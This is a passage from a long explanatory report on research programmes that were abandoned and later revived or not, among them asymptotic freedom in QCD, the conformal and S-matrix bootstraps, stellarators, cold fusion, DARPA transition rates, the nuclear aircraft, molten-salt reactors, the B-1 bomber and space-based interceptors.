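The strong force holds atomic nuclei together. In the 1950s physicists tried to describe it with quantum field theory, which treats particles as ripples in fields that fill space. The method had worked very well for electricity and magnetism, where it is called quantum electrodynamics (QED), but physicists made no progress with it on the strong force. The physicist David Gross recalls in *Twenty Five Years of Asymptotic Freedom* (1998) that nobody knew which fields to use, because accelerators kept producing new particles and none looked more basic than the rest. The usual technique also failed, because it adds up a series of ever smaller corrections, and the force was so strong that the corrections didn't get smaller.

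The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had a deeper objection. In quantum field theory, empty space contains short-lived pairs of particles and antiparticles. The pairs around an electron partly cancel its charge, so the charge looks smaller from far away than from close up. Frank Wilczek explains in his Nobel lecture, *Asymptotic Freedom*, that Landau expected this screening to go on for as long as there was any charge left to cancel. For QED with one kind of charged particle, the simplest approximation gives

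1/α = 1/α₀ + (2/(3π)) × ln(Λ/*m*)

Here α is the strength of the force measured from far away, α₀ is its strength at the shortest distance the theory covers, Λ is the energy needed to probe that distance, and *m* is the particle's mass in the same units. A complete theory has to work at every distance, however short, so Λ must go to infinity. The logarithm then goes to infinity and α goes to zero whatever the value of α₀, which means that particles that were supposed to attract and repel each other don't interact.

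For electricity this is harmless in practice. The measured α is about 1/137, and with that value the formula doesn't break down until Λ reaches roughly 10^280 times the electron's mass. If α were 1, the same formula would break down at about 110 times the particle's mass, which accelerators could reach. The strong-force theories physicists were trying had a coupling of about 14.

Landau concluded in an essay that, for the strong force, the Hamiltonian method (meaning field theory) was "dead and must be buried". Gross dates the essay to 1959, while *Conformal bootstrap* (Rychkov, 2025) dates it to 1960. Landau was well placed to judge, since he and his collaborators had done the calculations themselves. According to Gross, Landau and his colleague Isaak Pomeranchuk kept a generation of Soviet physicists away from field theory. Americans left for the more practical reason that they couldn't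 calculate anything.

Three developments had changed the situation by the early 1970s. From 1968, experimenters at the Stanford accelerator SLAC fired electrons at protons and found that a proton behaved as if it contained point-like pieces that hardly affected each other at short range. Kenneth Wilson had worked out much better methods for calculating how a force changes with distance. Gerard 't Hooft had shown that physicists could get sensible answers from Yang–Mills theories, a family of field theories from the mid-1950s in which the particles that carry the force are themselves charged.

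Gross planned to use the new methods to finish field theory off. He would first prove that only a force that fades at short range could explain the SLAC results, and then prove that no field theory contains such a force. By the spring of 1973 he and his colleagues had done both for every workable type of field theory except Yang–Mills. Gross and Wilczek, his student, expected the same answer there, and at one point a sign error gave it to them. When Gross corrected the error, the answer reversed. David Politzer, a student at Harvard, got the same result independently. In today's notation it is

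1/α(*Q*) = 1/α(μ) + ((33 − 2*n*)/(6π)) × ln(*Q*/μ)

where α(*Q*) is the strength of the strong force at energy *Q*, μ is a lower energy used for reference, and *n* is the number of kinds of quark, the particles inside protons. Quarks screen the charge just as electrons do, and contribute the −2*n*. The force carriers, called gluons, have the opposite effect and contribute the 33. With 16 kinds of quark or fewer, the gluons win, and the force gets weaker at higher energies and shorter distances. Physicists know of six kinds. They call this weakening asymptotic freedom, and it removes Landau's objection, because the strength no longer has to grow without limit at short range.

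The resulting theory, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), is now the accepted account of the strong force. Experiments have measured the predicted weakening of the force over a wide range of energies, and Gross, Politzer and Wilczek shared the 2004 Nobel Prize. Field theory therefore succeeded in its original aim after about 13 years of dormancy.

Landau's calculation has nevertheless held up. In an earlier essay, also called *Asymptotic Freedom*, Wilczek writes that later work has "largely vindicated Landau's intuition". QED and the old pion theory of the strong force almost certainly don't exist as complete theories. Wilczek adds in *QCD and Asymptotic Freedom* that he and Gross could not remove the problem from the theory of the weak force either. Landau went wrong when he extended his verdict to theories for which he had not done the calculation, including Yang–Mills, which had already been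 published. His guess was understandable. Gross says that physicists had checked many other theories, and every one behaved like QED.

The guess made contrary evidence easy to dismiss. In 1964 two Soviet physicists, V. S. Vanyashin and M. V. Terentev, calculated the effect of charged force carriers and got the right sign but the wrong size. They decided the result was absurd and blamed a known defect in their theory. In 1972 't Hooft mentioned the right behaviour at a meeting, but he didn't publish it and apparently didn't see what it meant for the strong force.

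### The bootstrap

While field theory was out of favour, many physicists turned to a programme led by Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley. Chew wanted to do without fields and had predicted that field theory would fade away, according to Gross's *Asymptotic Freedom and the Emergence of QCD*. He worked with the S-matrix, a table of numbers that gives the probability of each possible outcome when particles collide. The table has to meet some general conditions. For example, the probabilities must add up to 100%, and effects can't come before their causes. Chew conjectured that only one table met all the conditions, so that physicists could deduce the laws of nature from those conditions alone. No particle would be more fundamental than any other, and each would depend on the others for its existence, an idea known as the bootstrap.

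The bootstrap had an early success when Chew's students used it to predict the mass of a particle called the rho meson. According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Uncover Geometric ‘Theory Space’* (2017), this won many converts, but the rho turned out to be a special case. Gross, also Chew's student, lost faith at a 1966 conference, where the physicist Francis Low remarked that if the known particles satisfy the bootstrap's conditions, this shows only that the world is consistent and doesn't explain why those particles exist.

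QCD then matched the experiments better, and it also disproved Chew's central claim that consistency alone could pick out the real theory. QCD is one of an infinite family of Yang–Mills theories, with different charges and numbers of quarks, and each has its own consistent S-matrix. *Snowmass White Paper* (Kruczenski, Penedones and van Rees, 2022), a review by physicists who work on the modern version of the programme, calls the old idea "far too optimistic". Chew's followers abandoned the programme, but he carried on into the 1980s.

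A second bootstrap began in Moscow around 1970, to solve a different problem. Iron stops being magnetic when heated to its critical temperature, *T*c. Near *T*c, its atoms line up in patches whose typical size grows in proportion to |*T* − *T*c|^(−ν), where *T* is the temperature and ν is called a critical exponent. Water has the same exponents at the critical point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, and so does the three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that can each point only up or down. Alexander Polyakov and Alexander Migdal wanted to calculate these exponents from symmetry and consistency. Polyakov argued that a system at its critical point has conformal symmetry, which means roughly that it looks the same at every magnification.

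Their first method used a series of terms that nobody knew how to sum reliably. Wilson published his own approach to critical points, the renormalization group, in 1971, and within a few years it dominated the field. In his 1982 Nobel lecture, quoted by Rychkov, Wilson praised the Moscow bootstrap as the most promising method apart from his own but noted that it "receives very little attention today". He was unenthusiastic because he doubted the series converged, though he admitted nobody had tested this. His method was easier to use, and most physicists switched to it without finding out whether the older one worked.

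Polyakov had already dropped the series in 1974 and replaced it with an exact equation. In the early 1980s he and two colleagues solved the equation for the two-dimensional Ising model, using the infinitely many conformal symmetries that exist in two dimensions. There are too few in three dimensions, and he could not solve the equation there. "I basically started doing other things," he told Quanta Magazine. This is closer to an originator giving up on his own idea than any of the drug histories, although Polyakov stopped because he was stuck, not because he had decided the idea was wrong.

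The revival came from people with another purpose. In *Bounding scalar operator dimensions in 4D CFT*, Rattazzi, Rychkov and colleagues (2008) wanted to know whether a certain kind of conformal theory could do the job of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the mass of other particles. They looked for theories that could not satisfy Polyakov's equation, rather than trying to solve it.

The equation requires two ways of writing the same quantity to agree, so their difference must be zero. This difference is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient that can't be negative. As a toy example, suppose a proposed theory allows only the vectors (1, 2), (3, −1) and (2, 1). Adding the two components of each vector gives 3, 2 and 3. These are all positive, so no combination of the vectors with positive coefficients can add up to (0, 0), which rules out the theory even though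 we don't know any of the coefficients. In the real problem, the vectors are much longer, there are infinitely many of them, and a computer has to search for a weighted sum of components that is positive for every vector.

Rattazzi and colleagues could not yet do this in three dimensions, because nobody had explicit formulas for the vectors there. Others soon solved that problem, and in 2012 a group plotted which three-dimensional theories were allowed and found the Ising model at a sharp corner of the region. Polyakov had at first suspected a mistake in the 2008 method, and he didn't initially believe this result either. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, have since narrowed the region around the Ising model to give the most precise values so far. The table compares these with other estimates. The exponent η describes how quickly the link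 between magnets weakens with distance at the critical point, and the figures in brackets are the uncertainty in the last digits.

| Source of the estimate | η | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation of the model (Monte Carlo) | 0.036284(40) | 0.62998(5) |
| Earlier bootstrap | 0.0362978(20) | 0.6299710(40) |
| Bootstrap by Chang and colleagues | 0.036297612(48) | 0.62997097(12) |
| Reehorst's proven limits | 0.011 to 0.080 | 0.5650 to 0.6897 |

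The bootstrap value of ν agrees with the simulation's and is about 400 times more precise. This agreement is a demanding test because the simulation uses a quite different method.

The last row comes from Reehorst's *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (2026), which points out that physicists call these results rigorous although none of the published bounds is a theorem. The computer tests separate points rather than whole regions, approximates the vectors, checks only some of them and rounds its arithmetic. Reehorst closes all four gaps, but his range for ν is about half a million times wider than that of Chang and colleagues. He does not expect the published numbers to change noticeably. But the gaps can cause real errors, and Chang and colleagues found that the earlier bootstrap had slightly understated its uncertainty. Reehorst's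 theorem also covers only theories with conformal symmetry. Physicists have strong evidence, but no proof, that the three-dimensional Ising model has that symmetry at its critical point.

The success also prompted physicists to return to Chew's version. *Explorations in the Space of S-Matrices* (2022) names it as the main impetus. Physicists now aim to map all the consistent S-matrices, having given up the hope that there is only one. Some of the work is again about the particles that interested Chew. *From data to the analytic S-matrix* (2024) fits a bootstrap model to measurements of colliding pions, and *Primal Bootstrap for Pion Scattering at Large-N* (2026) describes a "remarkable renaissance". Pions are a convenient subject partly because QCD, once the rival theory, guarantees many of the conditions that the method assumes.

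The two bootstraps need different labels. Polyakov's was vindicated for its original aim, which was to calculate critical exponents from scratch. In three dimensions it lay dormant for at least 24 years, counting from his success in two dimensions. Chew's method was revived after roughly 40 years for a more modest aim, but his claim that nature is the only consistent possibility had been abandoned by 1973 and has not been revived.

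### The stellarator

Fusion reactors would get energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees for enough of them to collide hard enough to join. Fuel that hot is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. No solid wall can hold it, but a magnetic field can, because charged particles spiral along the field lines. If the lines run around a ring, they have no ends where the particles could escape. But the field is stronger on the inside of the ring than on the outside, which makes the particles drift out. To cancel the drift, the lines also have to wind around the tube that forms the ring, like the stripe on a barber's pole.

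In 1951, Lyman Spitzer, an astronomer at Princeton, proposed a fusion machine he called a stellarator, which used coils outside the plasma to twist the magnetic field confining it. Soviet physicists developed the tokamak, which gets much of this twist from an electric current in the plasma itself.

Plasma leaked from Princeton's stellarators at roughly the rate given by a formula named after the physicist David Bohm, in which hotter plasma escapes faster. A reactor that leaked at that rate would be hopeless. In August 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had reached about 10 million degrees and held its heat many times longer than Bohm's formula predicted. Western physicists doubted the temperature, so a British team took a laser to Moscow and confirmed it in 1969. Princeton then shut down its largest stellarator, the Model C, and rebuilt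 it as a tokamak, which was running in 1970.

Princeton, where the stellarator was invented, had abandoned it because a rival machine performed far better. The rival's better performance didn't show why stellarators leaked plasma or whether they had to, and there was already some evidence that the leakage was avoidable. In the 1960s a small stellarator at Garching, near Munich, had held a cool plasma much longer than Bohm's formula predicted, a result that colleagues called the Munich mystery. The Garching group and groups in Japan never stopped building stellarators.

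Stellarators did have a real disadvantage. A tokamak looks the same all the way round the ring, and this symmetry keeps most particles in. A stellarator's field lacks that symmetry, so some particles get caught where the field is weak and drift out, a loss known as neoclassical transport. In the early 1980s Allen Boozer, then at Princeton, showed that the drift depends on how the strength of the field varies, not on its direction. A field could therefore be very irregular and still keep its particles, provided its strength varied in the right pattern. Jürgen Nührenberg and his colleagues at Garching used computers to search for such patterns, with calculations that nobody could have done in 1969. They chose a plasma shape that held its particles well, then calculated what coils would produce it.

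The Wendelstein 7-X stellarator has run since 2015 in Greifswald, on Germany's Baltic coast. *A Wendelstein-7X Profile Database for Informed Transport Studies* (2025) gives the ring's radius as 5.5 metres and its plasma volume as about 30 cubic metres. The plasma sits inside 70 superconducting coils, 50 of them twisted and 20 flat. Measurements soon after the machine started found that its magnetic field matched the design to better than one part in 100,000.

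In 2021 the Wendelstein team reported that the design worked. Some of the machine's plasmas were so hot and dense that, in a stellarator without the computed shape, neoclassical losses alone would have exceeded the heating power. In February 2023 the machine sustained a plasma for eight minutes. On 22 May 2025 it set a record for the triple product, the usual measure of progress towards a reactor, which is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and the time it holds its energy. Wendelstein sustained this value for 43 seconds and beat the best tokamaks for plasmas lasting that long, although tokamaks still reach the highest values in short bursts.

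Spitzer's aim, a power station, is much further off. No stellarator has run on deuterium and tritium, whereas the British tokamak JET produced 69 megajoules of fusion energy from them in 2023. Now that neoclassical losses have been stopped, turbulence is the main source of loss. Wendelstein's operators can suppress it temporarily by firing in pellets of frozen hydrogen, and *Neural network predictions of plasma confinement loss in Wendelstein 7-X pellet-fueled discharges* (2026) is an attempt to predict when the improvement will end. A reactor must also confine the fast helium nuclei that fusion produces, because their energy has to keep the plasma hot. *Role of the radial electric field in the confinement of energetic ions* (2026) is part of the work on whether a stellarator can do this at full scale, which is still an open question. Nobody has built a stellarator power plant, though there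 are several designs, including Stellaris and Infinity Two from 2025 and the one behind *The fixed boundary plasma equilibrium basis for a one Gigawatt electric stellarator* (2026).

The stellarator's great advantage over the tokamak is that it doesn't need a current in the plasma. Such a current is hard to sustain and can collapse violently. The stellarator's advantage has shrunk, though. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes, longer than the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X ever had, but at lower performance.

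Princeton's return to stellarators was less successful. In the 2000s it began building a computer-designed one called NCSX, but the coils were so difficult to make and assemble that costs rose, and the US Department of Energy cancelled the machine in 2008. Judged by its original aim, the stellarator has been partly vindicated. Wendelstein has disproved the belief that stellarators must leak too much, but nobody has shown that they can produce electricity at a reasonable price.

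### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. The deuterium soaked into an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of it. The jar gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry, and they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

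Physicists objected that the heat had come without the radiation fusion should produce. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. One watt of heat would require about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill a person standing a metre away within an hour. Palladium also doesn't squeeze the nuclei together, since they sit further apart in the metal than in deuterium gas. Fleischmann and Pons therefore needed some new nuclear process to explain the heat. Dozens of laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. Several that had announced positive results withdrew them.

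A US Department of Energy panel reviewed the claims of cold fusion and reported in November 1989 that it had found no convincing evidence that the heat came from a nuclear process. It advised against a special research programme but was open to modest funding for well-designed experiments. The department reviewed the subject again in 2004, at the request of scientists who had kept working on it. About half of the 18 reviewers found the evidence for excess heat compelling. But two-thirds of those who addressed whether nuclear reactions had occurred did not think the evidence was conclusive, and only one was fully convinced. The department said the conclusions were much the same as in 1989.

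Fleischmann and Pons never gave up on cold fusion, so this report counts their work, like Shechtman's, as rejected rather than abandoned. Their funders did give up. The National Cold Fusion Institute, funded by the state of Utah, closed in 1991 when the money ran out, and Toyota stopped funding a laboratory in France in 1998.

The most careful retry of cold fusion began in 2015, when Google started funding a search by about 30 researchers that cost around $10 million. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) says the group was motivated by the possibility that science had dismissed the subject too early. They tried to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters consider necessary, but could not make stable samples. They ran 420 tests on hot metal powders in hydrogen, which others had claimed produced heat, and found none. They also fired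 pulses of deuterium ions at palladium and did not find the tritium that earlier experimenters had reported. They concluded that the work had "yet to yield any evidence" of cold fusion. Because they could not load the palladium fully, supporters can still argue that the necessary conditions were never tested, but the failure is also a reason to doubt that anyone in 1989 had achieved them.

Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia who led that project, then tried something more modest. *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025) describes a small particle accelerator that fires deuterium ions at palladium. Some of the ions fuse with deuterium already in the metal. On the other side of the palladium, an electrochemical cell pushes in more deuterium, much as Fleischmann and Pons did. When the researchers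 switched the cell on, the fusion rate rose by an average of 15%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points according to the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*.

The experiment succeeded, but it isn't evidence for cold fusion. The ions fuse because the accelerator makes them collide at high energy, which physicists have understood since the 1930s, and the cell only gives them more targets to hit. Fleischmann and Pons didn't use an ion beam. The science writer Philip Ball says that Berlinguette's team has been vindicated, but he stresses in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that the experiments are nothing like those of 1989 and don't support the original claim. The device isn't a source of energy either. Nature Asia gives its fusion output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input.

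### How well the objections predicted the outcome

The table answers the five questions for each case, with the two bootstraps apart.

| Programme | Who gave up, and why | What changed | Dormancy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory of the strong force | Landau and most leading theorists: a calculation, and lack of results | SLAC's experiments and better methods for Yang–Mills theories | About 13 years | Vindicated for its original aim |
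| Chew's bootstrap | Most of its followers: QCD did better | Success of the other bootstrap | About 40 years | Revived for a smaller aim; central claim false |
| Polyakov's bootstrap in three dimensions | Polyakov and most others: equation too hard, rival easier | A way to rule theories out, and computers | At least 24 years | Vindicated for its original aim |
| Stellarator | Princeton: tokamaks performed better | Computer design | About 30 years at Princeton, none at Garching | Partly vindicated for its original aim |
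| Cold fusion | Utah, Toyota and most scientists: failed replications | New money and better instruments | Short, because small groups continued | Not vindicated |

The table has only one or two cases of each kind, so it can't establish the pattern it seems to show, that programmes can recover from every objection except failed replication. One way to test this is to look for other programmes that met the same objections but had different outcomes.

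A calculation is the most exact of the four objections, and Landau's did distinguish theories that would fail from those that would survive when applied to one theory at a time. It ruled out the pion theory of the strong force, which has not been revived. It failed as a verdict on field theory in general because it did not cover theories that nobody had yet worked out. In 1960 an outsider could have asked Landau which field theories his argument covered, and an accurate answer would have left out Yang–Mills.

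A rival's success is harder to interpret, because it can refute an idea or merely draw people away from it. QCD refuted Chew's claim that only one consistent theory exists. The renormalization group drew people away from Polyakov's programme by giving quicker answers, without refuting it. Both bootstrap programmes lost most of their supporters in the same decade, so an observer could not have told from the loss of support which one still had a future. Wilson's admission that nobody had tested the series was a better clue.

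Sometimes a design that falls behind never catches up. Magnetic mirrors, another type of fusion device, are straight tubes with a stronger magnetic field at each end. They also fell behind tokamaks, and in 1986 the US government mothballed a $372 million mirror machine in California before it had run an experiment. Researchers have since returned to mirrors, as they did to stellarators, but no mirror has come close to a good tokamak. Nobody in 1970 or 1986 could have predicted from the size of the performance gap which of the two designs would improve. It would have been more useful to know whether researchers understood the cause of the leak, which those at Princeton did not.

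A failed replication takes away evidence for an idea, but the idea can survive if it has other support. Cold fusion had little support apart from the reported heat, and there were strong theoretical reasons to doubt it, so when other researchers could not reproduce the heat, there was almost no reason left to believe in it. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that aluminium cylinders in his laboratory were vibrating in response to gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s few physicists believed him. The failed replications were right about his signals, but Einstein's theory was well tested and still predicted the waves, and physicists kept building better detectors. In 2015 the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves with a different kind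 of instrument, at a strength that Weber's cylinders could never have picked up.

The physicists who gave up were mostly right about the specific version they abandoned. The pion theory, Chew's uniqueness claim, the Model C stellarator and the Utah cold fusion cell have not been revived. Physicists instead revived related versions that the original objections had not covered, usually with a tool or result that did not exist when people stopped. The philosopher Imre Lakatos took such revivals as a reason never to call a programme's defeat final, but someone who had refused to stop in 1960 or 1969 might still have spent many years with nothing new to try.

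## Terminated defence research projects

A defence project usually ends on a known date, when a government cancels it, whereas physicists tend to leave a programme one at a time. The reason for the cancellation is often harder to establish than the date. Governments can cancel even a weapon that works because it costs too much, a rival weapon looks better, or a new president campaigned against it. Restarting the project shows that somebody with money wants the weapon again, but only a realistic test can show that the idea behind it was right.

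Weapons can also enter service without passing tests as strict as those for drugs. The closest equivalent to the FDA is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that judges how weapons perform in realistic conditions but can't stop the armed forces from buying them. Its 2016 report mentions performance problems that the forces either fixed before deployment or disclosed to the commanders who depended on the equipment.

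### Counts of handovers and cancellations

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for risky military research and relies on others to turn the results into equipment, a handover the Pentagon calls transition. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) followed 18 programmes that DARPA began in the 1991 financial year and found that 12 (67%) had passed a product to the armed forces. Seven of the nine programmes that were consortia with industry or projects to insert a technology into military systems succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. With so few programmes, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 44% to 84%.

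DARPA paid for the study, which used a generous definition of success. Richardson counted a technology as a success if a major development programme adopted it, even if no equipment containing it had reached the troops. By that rule, DARPA would get credit for its early work on Future Combat Systems, a network of army vehicles, drones and sensors that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. The study also leaves out classified work.

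DARPA's poor records may have hidden other successes. Richardson's team had already compiled a list of products that DARPA handed over in the 1990s, but it contained only half of the successes from the 1991 group. Programme managers leave after a few years, and companies that develop a technology further often don't mention who paid for the early research.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later examined 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between the 2010 and 2014 financial years. The sample therefore excluded programmes that DARPA had stopped early, which would be the most relevant here. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) gives no overall transition rate, because DARPA had defined and assessed transition too inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a project that DARPA had counted as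 a success because of "follow-on development" but GAO counted as a failure because its funding had ended.

Other Pentagon schemes report rates in the same range as Richardson's, but they mostly start with more mature technology. GAO reviewed such schemes and found that they reported an average rate of over 70%. In a later review, it found that half of 44 completed projects had reached users.

The US Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016) counts cancellations of large weapons programmes. According to Fort Worth Business' *Pentagon spent $58 billion on weaponry it ended up canceling*, the department cancelled 22 of the 136 major programmes that it tracked in advanced development from 1997 to 2015, after spending $58.3 billion on those 22. That is 16% of the programmes, though the article prints 17%. Future Combat Systems and the Comanche, a scout helicopter,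 account for just over half of the money. The department cancelled a mini-submarine because it was at least six years late, an army radio because it had become too expensive per unit, and an underwater drone for finding mines because it was unreliable.

Late-stage drugs fail much more often: 344 of 640 (54%) did in the 2016 study. Weapons at this stage may be more likely to succeed because engineers can test components on the ground, but drug companies also face trial results that they can't easily ignore. *Why Major Acquisition Programs Fail*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, points out that totals of this kind cover only outright terminations. The US Navy planned 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers and built three, a cut that such totals would miss.

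Neither Richardson nor the Department of Defense followed programmes after they ended, so these numbers can't give a retry rate, let alone an overall revival rate. The Comanche helicopter shows why such a rate would be hard to calculate. The Army cancelled it in 2004, a cheaper replacement from Bell in 2008, and another new scout helicopter in 2024. Each was a different design for the same job, so the last two count as failed retries only if the core idea is the job rather than the design.

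### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that was meant to stay in the air for days. A reactor, instead of burning fuel, would heat the air in its jet engines. General Electric ran engines on reactor heat on the ground in Idaho, and a converted B-36 bomber carried a small reactor on 47 test flights between 1955 and 1957. The flights tested the shielding, and the plane flew on ordinary engines.

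The main difficulty was that the shielding needed to stop neutrons and gamma rays was too heavy for an aircraft, though a submarine could carry it. Designers tried to save weight by dividing the shielding between the reactor and the crew, but that left people on the ground exposed when the plane landed. A crash could also have scattered the reactor's contents.

President Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961. He told Congress that after about 15 years and $1 billion, a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. The need had also shrunk, because ballistic missiles could now reach the Soviet Union in half an hour and tankers could refuel bombers in flight.

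Sixty-five years later, nobody has revived the crewed nuclear aircraft, and no advance has made the shielding light. The closest relative is Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile. Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown 14,000 kilometres, but outsiders have not been able to confirm the distance. A missile has no crew to shield, so even a successful one would not answer the main objection to the aircraft.

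### The molten-salt reactor

The aircraft project left behind an idea for a different kind of reactor. An aircraft reactor has to run very hot without heavy, high-pressure pipes. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee therefore dissolved the uranium fuel in molten fluoride salt, which stays liquid at high temperatures without pressurisation. They ran a small reactor of this kind for a few days in 1954. As interest in the aircraft faded, they turned to designing reactors for power stations.

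Their second reactor ran from 1965 to 1969, for more than 15,000 hours according to Morgan (2026), in *The Forgotten Fuel That Could Power Shipping’s Future*. They hoped that later versions would make their own fuel from thorium, a metal that is more common than uranium but can't sustain a chain reaction. A thorium nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns into usable uranium in two steps:

thorium-232 + neutron → thorium-233 → protactinium-233 → uranium-233

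The first decay has a half-life of about 22 minutes and the second about 27 days.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the work on the molten-salt reactor, cut off funding in 1973 and restored some of it a year later. Its successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, ended the programme for good in 1976. The commission had found real problems, including cracks in the metal that held the salt, but it had also committed most of its reactor budget to a rival design cooled by liquid sodium. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge until 1973, went on defending the molten-salt reactor. The sodium-cooled design didn't succeed in America either, and Congress stopped paying for its demonstration plant in 1983, before it was built.

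China took up the thorium molten-salt reactor in 2011. The Brazilian article *Cientistas chineses avançam em energia nuclear usando pesquisa abandonada pelos EUA* (Superinteressante) says that the Chinese researchers started from American work that had once been secret, and mentions reports of unsuccessful Chinese attempts since the 1970s. According to the Taiwanese report *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (蕃新聞, 2026), the test reactor in Gansu province first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023 and reached full power in June 2024. The operators added thorium in October 2024, and in November 2025 they reported that some of it had turned into uranium.

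The achievement is narrower than some headlines suggest. Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα άνοιξε τον δρόμο και η Τουρκία μπαίνει στο παιχνίδι* points out that Oak Ridge had already run its reactor on uranium-233. Physicists had also known for decades that thorium could produce uranium-233. The Chinese reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat, about a quarter of what Oak Ridge's did. China has gained modern data from a working reactor with thorium in it.

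China plans to build a 10-megawatt research reactor, then a demonstration plant of about 100 megawatts around 2035. The hardest problem, which Oak Ridge also faced, is finding metals that can survive decades of radiation and hot salt. Chinese researchers have developed a nickel alloy that they say corrodes much more slowly, but only a long run in a large plant can test that. The molten-salt reactor has been revived after about 35 years for its second aim, generating electricity, but hasn't yet been vindicated. Work on its first aim, powering an aircraft, has not resumed.

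### The B-1 bomber

The B-1 was supposed to replace the B-52 and fly low and fast beneath Soviet radar. Prototypes were flying when President Carter announced in June 1977 that he would not put it into production. He thought the new bombers were a poor buy at about $100 million each when old B-52s could launch long-range cruise missiles from outside Soviet defences. His officials also knew about secret research on stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect. It isn't clear how much this research influenced him, since the first stealth demonstrator didn't fly until that December.

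Ronald Reagan attacked the cancellation of the B-1 in his 1980 campaign, and in October 1981, as president, he ordered 100 of the planes. By then engineers had made the B-1 harder to see on radar and cut its top speed from more than twice the speed of sound to about 1.25 times, but the change of president mattered more to its revival than the redesign.

The B-1 hardly counts as abandoned under the definition used for drugs and physics. Carter never claimed that it wouldn't fly, and he let prototype testing continue until 1981. The gap of just over four years was only in production orders. The restart didn't settle the argument either, because Reagan also kept Carter's cruise missiles and went ahead with a stealth bomber, the B-2, so the country bought all three.

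The B-1 entered service in 1986. It first saw combat over Iraq in 1998, with conventional bombs, after the Air Force had taken it off nuclear duty. It has dropped many more since then, and the Air Force still flies more than 40 of the planes. This record vindicates the B-1 as a conventional bomber, but its original aim was to reach Soviet targets in a nuclear war, and nobody ever tested whether it could. Carter's judgement has also held up fairly well, since the Air Force plans to retire the B-1 before the much older B-52.

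### Space-based interceptors

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". By the end of the decade, his Strategic Defense Initiative had settled on a scheme called Brilliant Pebbles, in which thousands of small satellites, each with sensors and a rocket, would ram enemy missiles. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are still burning, because it is slow, bright and easy to track, and hasn't yet released its warheads or any decoys.

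The physical objection is that satellites can't hover over one country. They circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, so nearly all of them are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. If an interceptor has *t* seconds to reach its target at an average speed *v*, it can cover a distance *r* = *vt*. With interceptors spread evenly around an Earth of radius *R*, the fraction within reach of a given launch site is roughly the area of a circle of radius *r* divided by the area of the globe:

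π*r*² / (4π*R*²) = *r*² / (4*R*²)

To have one interceptor in reach, the defender therefore needs about 4*R*²/*r*² in orbit.

Suppose a missile burns for three minutes and the defender takes the first minute to detect it and decide to fire. An interceptor that averages 5 kilometres a second can cover 600 kilometres in the remaining two. With the Earth's radius *R* = 6,371 kilometres, the defender needs about 450 interceptors in orbit for one missile, and about 4,500 for ten launched together. If the defender loses another minute, the range halves and the number needed for ten missiles quadruples to about 18,000. The estimate is rough because it ignores misses, which would raise it, and orbits that pass more often over the launch sites, which would lower it.

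This is the basis of the cost objection, since each missile an enemy adds forces the defender to put hundreds more interceptors in orbit. Atmospheric drag also brings low satellites down after several years, so the defender has to keep replacing them.

The Clinton administration ended the space-based programme in 1993. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Congress had cut the budget, and a 1972 treaty with Moscow banned such weapons. None of the three test flights of Brilliant Pebbles hardware had fully succeeded either, but the project was far too young for those results to show whether the idea could work.

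President Trump revived space-based interceptors in January 2025 as part of a missile shield now called Golden Dome. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) links the new scheme directly to Brilliant Pebbles. The United States had left the treaty in 2002. The price of putting a kilogram into orbit has fallen from tens of thousands of dollars on the space shuttle to a few thousand, and SpaceX now runs thousands of satellites at once. These changes weaken the cost objection but don't affect the geometry problem, which would be worse against missiles that burn for a shorter time.

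ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that the Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion to develop prototype orbital interceptors. Flight tests should begin in 2027, followed by a final test in 2029 in which an interceptor must destroy a missile in flight, and purchases could start in 2030. Northrop Grumman, one of the 12, hopes to move faster. The company says it has finished successful ground tests and will have demonstration interceptors in orbit in 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Targets Next Year For On-Orbit SBI “Capability”*.

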